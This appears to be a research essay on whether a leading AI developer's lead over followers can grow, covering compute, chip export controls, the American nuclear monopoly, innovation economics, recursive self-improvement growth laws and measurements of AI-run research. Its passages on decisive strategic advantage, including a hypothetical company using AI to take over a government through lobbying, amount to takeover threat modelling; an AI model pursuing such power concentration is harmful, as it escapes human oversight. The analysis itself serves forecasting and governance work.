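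Finding better algorithms also takes compute, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour and a tenth of the research compute, a follower would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. So a leader that trains its models with little compute may still be ahead because it has more chips for experiments. A follower can overcome this disadvantage only as far as it can learn the results without repeating the research.

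Estimates of how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year for levels that someone has already reached, which are the levels a follower is trying to match. The higher figures depend heavily on starting from models like xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

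At the sixfold rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match today's leading model in about 15 months. At 16-fold it would take ten months, and at 60-fold about seven. The lags that researchers have measured are mostly four to eight months, near or below the short end of this range. Perhaps the faster rates are more accurate, or perhaps followers are closer to the leader in training compute than in compute for other uses. Distillation could also explain part of the difference.

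### Access to chips

A leader's government can cut off a follower's access to chips, which the leader cannot do by keeping its models internal. In May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States to cut off China's access. It put the American lead over China at several months or more and argued that it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic said Chinese developers have the talent to keep up but not the compute, and have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It cited a projection that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

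Anthropic expects its two proposed measures, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, to reinforce each other. Distilling a model takes compute, so fewer chips would mean less distillation. More compute lets the leader run more experiments and find more algorithms, and this advantage should compound as AI takes over the research.

Anthropic wants democracies to have time to set the rules for AI, and thinks China would be more willing to negotiate about safety if it were well behind. It also fears that companies in a close race would skip safety precautions. Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict, and the essay does not explain how the company arrived at 12 to 24 months. But the mechanism is plausible, and if it worked, China would be much less able to check the leader by matching its systems.

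Until recently, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not the use of chips elsewhere by people in China over the internet. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

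A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). To prevent smuggling, the rule also requires licences to ship these chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, describes it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls.

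Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Even if each new model still came out as close behind the leader as before, a 12-month cycle would raise the average lag by three months and the longest by six, because the lag grows every day between releases. With less compute, the models would probably also be further behind at release. These expectations date from the first week of the rule, and the effect will depend on how well the United States enforces it.

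A country can also offset a smaller total of compute by concentrating it in one project, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, points out. In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings together the country's leading AI researchers and much of its compute. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If five American companies shared that equally, each would have 2.2 times as much as a single Chinese project that used everything China had. By Tadepalli's formula, with equal labour, the Chinese project would make software progress about 70% as fast as each company, but about a third as fast as a single American project with all of the American compute.

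## What earlier technological leads show

In 2019 Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff, 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, would let a single project gain a decisive strategic advantage. His first premise was that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. His main example was the Germany of 1939, which he gave about a 90% chance of beating all the armies of 1910 combined. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too.

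If technology changes ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 years used to. At 100 times the speed, that much change takes about four months. So Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

Leads that long are fairly common, and Kokotajlo argued that a leader could lengthen one by keeping its discoveries secret. In his model, each project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone publishes. The leader therefore stays ahead as long as it holds the largest stock of secrets, even if the rest of the world combined innovates more. He expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy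 leaks far more than one company.

Christiano objected that a company that sells nothing can't buy as much hardware or as many inventions from others as one that sells its technology. In a fast-growing economy, its backers would soon be poor compared with its rivals' backers.

Another reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on trade that didn't exist in 1910. Germany had no large reserves of fuel or munitions, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Its tanks would have advanced quickly and then run out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there, but he conceded that he might be wrong. The objection applies even more to a company, because a developer whose software is decades ahead still has to get its chips and electricity from the same economy as everyone else.

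### The flaw in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo stood by his estimate of how long a lead would have to be to give a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but withdrew his argument that a leader could keep one that long. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has that the follower lacks, and the time the follower would need to get them. That time shrinks automatically when everyone's research speeds up.

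Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and the follower gains 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If all research becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 a year and can make up the 90 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas, which is as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead at the old pace.

Whether the leader can do this depends on where its ideas come from. If no project shares anything, and each one's pace is proportional to the ideas it has, the leader's stock of secrets grows as fast as its research does. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them (the capability gap) grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind (the calendar lag). But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower gets those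 too, so the leader's stock of secrets grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks sharply.

The speed of leaks matters in a similar way. Suppose the leader makes 30 discoveries a year and each stays secret for a year. It will have about 30 secrets at any time. If research becomes ten times as fast and leaks do not, it will have about 300 and will still be about a year ahead. But if leaks also become ten times as fast, each secret will last only about five weeks. The leader will still have about 30 secrets, and its lead will shrink to about five weeks. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help a leader, but was unsure whether they would help enough to offset the automatic shortening of its lead. Fast leaks may also help followers less than this arithmetic suggests, because followers need time to learn how to use what they have stolen.

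Kokotajlo wrote that his corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion": the more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for one of them to dominate. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change. He guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain one. He imagined such a company using its technology to help it take over a government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

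### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. Yet the United States did not come to dominate the world, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

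One reason is that the United States had few bombs and could not easily deliver them. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate*, Avey puts the American stockpile at two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry the bombs, and teams could assemble only two bombs a day. When the air force simulated an attack late in 1948, no crew hit its target.

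Secrecy made the problem worse. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a 1947 war plan that called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and repeating the attack if necessary. The planners had little access to stockpile information and assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were barely 50. Some bombers could have reached their targets only on one-way missions.

War would also have brought heavy losses, and more bombs would not have prevented all of them. American officials estimated that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry, and then raise an army big enough to retake Europe or threaten Russia itself. They did not expect the bombing alone to win the war. The Soviet Union could therefore check the United States with conventional forces years before it had a bomb.

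American leaders were also unwilling to start a war. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of a preventive war was widespread but conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first. President Truman limited the 1950 military budget to about $15 billion, although the armed services had asked for $29 billion. He feared that rearming would provoke the Soviet Union. But he did approve a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons if war came. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats the decision not to attack as mainly a moral one. But it is easier to refrain from a war that you expect to be long and ruinous, so the moral explanation is hard to separate from the military ones.

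Espionage helps explain why the monopoly was short, but not why the United States didn't exploit it. Avey cites historians who believe that Soviet intelligence also had accurate information about the number of American bombs. That would have made it harder for the United States to bluff.

The monopoly still seems to have made the Soviet Union more cautious. During the blockade, it left the air routes to Berlin open and helped manage the air traffic. It eventually lifted the blockade without achieving its main aim, which was to prevent the creation of a West German state. Avey attributes some of this restraint to fear of the bomb but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about Soviet decisions during the crisis.

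Shortages would restrain an AI leader less than they restrained the United States during its nuclear monopoly. The United States needed years to build a large stockpile, and reached nearly 300 bombs only in mid-1950, after the monopoly had ended. An AI developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has. The developer would still need machines or people to act in the physical world, and rivals could do it great damage in a war if its AI could not disable their weapons. The developer's willingness to attack would depend on who controlled it.

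A leader may also not need a large overall lead. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that a small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough for a decisive advantage if attack is easier than defence and the attacker can rebuild afterwards. If Sotala is right, how many years ahead earlier leaders were is a poor guide to how far ahead an AI leader would have to be.

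The nuclear monopoly disproves the claim that a large technological lead always brings domination. It cannot show how likely domination is with AI, because it is a single case and atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares the two technologies, finds that even a loose analogy can provide warnings and policy ideas. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a warning against agreements that lock in one side's technological advantage. Applying nuclear policies directly to AI would require the two technologies to be much more alike.

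### Why trailing firms often innovate more

Economists have far more cases of commercial leads to study. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as its profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it does not. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year from its current product, a follower earns $10 million, and a new product would earn $150 million for whichever firm developed it. The follower would gain $140 million, but the leader would gain only $50 million, because the new product would replace the one already earning it $100 million. Economists call this the replacement effect.

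The leader has more reason to invest if it expects that the follower will otherwise succeed. If the follower's success would cut the leader's profit to 20 million, succeeding first is worth 130 million to the leader. The follower still gains slightly more in this example, but with other numbers the leader would gain more.

Makers of hard-disk drives faced this choice repeatedly as the standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. Igami estimated a model of the industry and used it to simulate what would have happened if firms had ignored each of their motives in turn. The replacement effect explained at least 51% of the delay, even though established makers could develop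 the new drives more cheaply and had strong reasons to introduce them first.

Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) found that disk-drive firms innovated more when they trailed the leader. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies in which trailing firms tried harder to catch up.

The replacement effect does not seem to be holding back AI leaders. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 twice within six months of releasing it. With several companies so close, a leader that delays a better model will probably lose customers to a rival. Lerner found that trailing mattered less when firms made drives for their own use. Similarly, a developer that builds a model for its own research has fewer sales to lose by replacing it.

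Leaders can also have more reason to invest than followers when being ahead makes their research more productive. Ofek and Sarvary, in *R&D, Marketing, and the Success of Next-Generation Products* (2003), model firms that repeatedly compete to make the next leading product. In the simplest version, a firm's chance of winning is its share of total effective research, meaning spending multiplied by productivity. If one leader and two followers are equally productive, each spends the same amount and has a one-in-three chance. Their equations imply that a leader twice as productive per dollar as each follower will spend 1.5 times as much as each of them and win 60% of the time, while a leader ten times as productive will spend 1.9 times as much and win about 90% of the time.

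Ofek and Sarvary found that an advantage in reputation has the opposite effect on spending, with followers outspending the leader. They spend just enough more to have an equal chance of winning, unless the leader's reputation is very strong. A disk-drive maker's lead could come partly from its reputation and customers, and its drives did not help develop the next generation. An AI model that does research raises its developer's productivity directly, so the leader may have the most to gain from investing in the next model. This advantage is smaller if followers can buy the same AI model. It could be larger than in these calculations if it builds up over several generations, because in the basic economic model a follower gains the leader's full advantage after one win.

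A follower that expects never to overtake may stop investing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), consider two firms racing for a patent that isn't valuable enough to pay for both firms' research. If the follower cannot overtake, even a tiny head start makes it drop out immediately, because it knows it would have to quit anyway once the leader became the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. But the follower may keep going if it could make a breakthrough before the leader, or catch up before the leader notices. AI followers have another reason to continue, since they can make money from models that are not the best.

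Secrecy can also help a leader extend its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that could all benefit from slowing down together. The longer a firm can keep a new model internal, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the arrangement. If rivals could see each other's internal models, it would be harder for a leader to pull ahead unnoticed, but also for a follower to catch up unnoticed.

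## Whether AI-run research speeds up its own developer

Whether research feedback makes a lead compound depends on how much a developer's own systems speed up its research. Economists often describe such a process with a single growth law, which Ord examines in detail:

dA/dt = c × A^p

A is the capability of the developer's AI, dA/dt is how fast it grows, c sets the overall pace, and p measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If p is 0, existing capability does not help, and A rises by the same amount every month. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the monthly gain, which makes growth exponential. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the monthly gain, so the percentage growth rate rises too.

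### A constant lag and a changing gap

Suppose a follower has as much compute as the leader, learns nothing from it, and takes the same path L months later. The calendar lag is then always L, but the capability gap can still change, and p determines how.

If p is below 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks towards 1. For example, if p is 1/2, capability grows with the square of time. With a lag of six months, the leader's systems are then four times as capable as the follower's one year after the leader starts from nothing, 1.8 times as capable after two years, and 1.2 times after five. The absolute difference keeps growing, but it becomes small relative to either side's capability.

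If p is exactly 1, the ratio never changes. If the follower lags by six months and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

If p is above 1, the ratio grows without limit as the blow-up date approaches, the finite date on which capability would reach infinity under this law. For p of 2 and a lag of six months, the ratio is 1 plus 6 divided by the number of months left before that date. It is 1.5 when twelve months remain, 2 when six remain and 7 when one remains. The follower is still six months behind at that point, although it is improving faster than ever before.

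These figures illustrate the law and are not forecasts, and they do not cover every way a gap can widen. Suppose p is 1 and a new tool doubles c, so that capability doubles every three months instead of every six. Even if the follower gets the same tool six months later, the ratio rises from 2 to 4 and stays there. A one-off speed-up like this widens the gap only once, whereas the gap keeps widening when p is above 1.

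The gap can grow without limit even if the leader's capability stays finite on every date. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the leader would be 5.8 times as capable at the end of month six as it was at the start, and 54 times as capable at the end of month twelve as at the end of month six.

All of this, including whether a gap is widening, depends on how one measures capability. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a player's strength, so the same progress looks linear in rating points and exponential in strength. If a leader stays twice as strong as a rival while both improve, the difference in their strength grows, but the difference in their ratings stays at 120 points.

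### What p depends on

In recent models, A often stands for efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a developer gets from a given amount of compute. This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. A ratio of 2 then means that the leader can run twice as many AI researchers as the follower on the same chips.

Ord shows how p follows from two other numbers in such a model, λ and β. λ measures how much a bigger workforce helps. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2 to the power λ, which is usually less than 2 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and compute is fixed, p equals 1 + λ − β.

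So p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, p is 1.3, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% less time than the one before. If β is 1 instead, p is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer. A small error in λ or β can change whether doublings get faster or slower, and researchers can measure both only roughly. Ord adds that even an accurate measurement over a limited period could not show whether growth would later explode, since λ and β might change.

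A model of efficiency alone also leaves out capability. If an AI system cannot do some part of research, more copies of it cannot do that part either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two kinds of progress separately. Better efficiency gives a developer more AI research per unit of compute, and better capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in the model are complements, so the ones left to humans limit overall progress. If humans need a tenth of the original time for their share of a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only ten times as fast.

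### Why real growth would stop short

No real process can follow the law all the way to its blow-up date. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to work in cycles, designing a system, training it, and then using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of improvement.

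In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how computer speed could explode if computers did the research that doubles it. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But chips take time to make, however fast their designers think. Eth and Davidson (2025) considered a version in which AI systems keep shortening their own training, and Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not expect the improvements to continue forever.

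Some feedback loops are already very short. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these rewrites soon stop helping unless the model itself changes. Designing better pretraining takes months, and developing the next generation of chipmaking machines takes decades.

The capability gap that a given lag produces also depends on generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. If each trip doubles capability and takes three months, a follower six months behind is two trips behind, and the leader is 4 times as capable. If automation cuts the trip to one month, the same lag is six trips, and the leader is 64 times as capable. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. A government could then judge the gap better than it could from the lag alone.

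Ord thinks a plausible explosion would speed up until the generation time stopped falling, continue as a fast exponential, and then level off. In the example, the ratio would climb to 64 and stay there for a time. It would fall back to 1 once both sides reached the same ceiling, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the follower. The ceiling might come from the limits of current chips, neural networks or the available training data, and might be well below the highest physically possible intelligence.

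### Whether scarce compute stops the acceleration

A developer can run more AI researchers as its software improves, but they all share the same chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far extra labour can make up for compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, more labour can keep raising research output even when compute is fixed, for instance through better choice of experiments. Fixed compute limits output if the elasticity is below 1, however much labour is added.

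In the second case a larger AI workforce eventually adds nothing, and p falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β. Then p could exceed 1 only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

The estimate of how easily compute can substitute for research staff uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not all four existed throughout, so there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the simpler of two models, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute is associated with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. At that elasticity (2.58), compute and staff are close substitutes, so scarce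 compute would not stop the acceleration.

Their second model assumes that researchers must test new methods on models close in size to the best current ones. It therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Because models grew so fast, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages even as chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the model rules out a true negative value. On this estimate, more researchers without more near-frontier experiments would add nothing.

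Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate described research correctly, allowing for training compute should have made little difference to the result, but it made an enormous difference.

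Under the second model, the sign to look for is AI systems that are better than people at predicting from small tests how a method will work at full size. If a test a thousandth as large is enough to make that prediction, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, which would ease the bottleneck without any new chips.

Even if compute and labour are good substitutes, λ still has to exceed β. Whitfill and Wu cite Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), who find this possible, though the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields. Tadepalli's formula is an intermediate case. It gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so p is above 1 only if β is below 0.55.

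Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that might hold research back: the compute that runs the AI researchers, the compute for final training runs, data, and the human labour that AI cannot yet replace.

### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of AI-run research inside a company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways for outsiders to track how much of Anthropic's research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

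To lead a task in this sense, Claude must be able to complete most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No task reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

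It is awkward for a model to rate its own contribution. The rating also measures who does the work, which is weak evidence of how fast the work goes. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but people still need just as long for the slowest step, the next model arrives no sooner. Claude's share of the work also rises when it takes over a task that a person could have done equally fast.

The figures on code have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The technology site The Decoder also reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

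Asking staff how much faster they work is no more reliable. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which software developers used AI tools for some of their tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people can still misjudge their own speed.

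OpenAI's announcements also describe what its systems can do. In September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on compute, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to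 AI, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

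When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations, both concerning measurement rather than a leader pulling away from the rest. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Anthropic's internal models do not fit the view that the company made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and then went on improving at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

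Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the result surprised people who had reason to expect less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

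Anthropic's own statements were more cautious in the summer. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.

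Doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times given the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Cotra thinks the figure may by now be about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

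This helps explain how Claude can do so much of the work while progress only doubles. It also shows why the doubling does not settle the value of p. AI help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and faster still for progress to accelerate again. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That gives some support to those who expect a p above 1, but a lasting rise in c could also explain a single doubling.

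A developer six months behind the leader would now trail by what used to be a year of improvement on a scale where progress had been steady, such as Epoch's index, whether or not the pace doubles again.

### The sceptics and Patel's change of mind

The technology writer Ramez Naam does not expect an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He argues that AI does worse at real research than at benchmarks, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and stresses that better data could change his estimate.

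Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings, six weeks later, weaken that claim, at least for Anthropic. They weaken Naam's main argument less, because a loop can double the pace of research and still be too weak to sustain itself once the supply of money and chips stops growing.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become central to AI research without setting off an explosion. An explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement makes the next one bigger, and that no gains are lost along the way. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three. An agent can run many experiments to lower a model's error on a test, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together, which is much harder than improving one score.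 In the later stages of training, Lambert writes, more than 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. The more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they repeat each other's work.

Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. This corresponds to a p near 0 in the growth law. The ratio would then shrink towards 1, and a follower with a constant lag would gradually matter more. But Lambert also sees two or perhaps three companies forming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Slow feedback alone would not give a follower the resources to keep its lag constant.

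A shortage of data could also slow AI-run research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn only from experience, including judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

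Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replies that AI can learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so much more efficient learning is clearly possible, and an AI that has mastered research might discover how to achieve it. Davidson also expects that spending money will solve much of the problem, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Reed doubts that automated researchers will be good at finding fundamentally new approaches. The two sides disagree mostly about timing. An automated researcher might transform the world within months, or the missing discoveries might take five or even 20 years.

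The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to agree with Reed. Transformer quotes his suspicion that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every field. In November 2026 he said he had changed his mind, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything. But AI improves quickly wherever it can check its own answers, as it did in mathematics, and Patel argues that it can do so in AI research. Researchers can easily measure a model's error in predicting unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also tend to spread beyond the task that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

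This answers part of Lambert's objection well, because narrow measures have guided general progress before. But it does not show that AI can choose which measure to pursue and make many improvements fit together, which is where Lambert expects the losses.

On data, Patel relies on the study with Han, in which the gains from better data came mainly from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial data. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in law or medicine, so an automated researcher presumably could too.

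But the study covers only pretraining, and many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck in that work. For example, the company needs expert attackers to train models to resist attacks, and few are available to hire. Patel's evidence does not show that this bottleneck has gone away, although expert time may matter less as models learn more efficiently.

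Erdil's forecast of a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 falls between these positions. That is low for someone whose own research allows for a p above 1, but far too high to ignore. The sceptics have identified real obstacles, but they do less to explain why those obstacles did not prevent the speed-up that METR found. Patel describes a plausible mechanism but offers no measurement of how strong it will be.

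Patel imagines AI researchers compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. A follower six months behind would then be missing about three years' worth of that progress. If Lambert is right, it would be missing about as much as it is today.

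## A model of how long a follower needs to catch up

Patel's follower would be missing three years' worth of progress only if it were still six months behind after the leader sped up. The growth law in the previous section assumed that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds diffusion. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model for a game about agreements to pause AI development. In its simplest version, the follower's speed is

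a + δ × G

G is the capability gap, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, by whatever route. If the leader is 60 points ahead on a capability scale and δ is 0.1, the follower gains six points a month through diffusion, in addition to what it gains from its own research.

### If the leader stops

Suppose a government orders the leader to pause. The follower's own research then closes the same number of points every month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. The follower draws level after

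ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, or δG/a. To see why, add the constant a/δ to the gap. The sum shrinks by exponential decay at the rate δ. The follower has caught up when only a/δ is left, which means the sum has shrunk by a factor of 1 + u, and decay at that rate takes ln(1 + u)/δ months to do this.

Gan calls the calendar lag at the halt the "raw lead". A follower that has been keeping pace would close the gap in that time if it held its speed, but it slows down because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. Catching up therefore takes longer than the raw lead, by a factor of (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. This factor is close to 1 when the follower relies on its own research, and it rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

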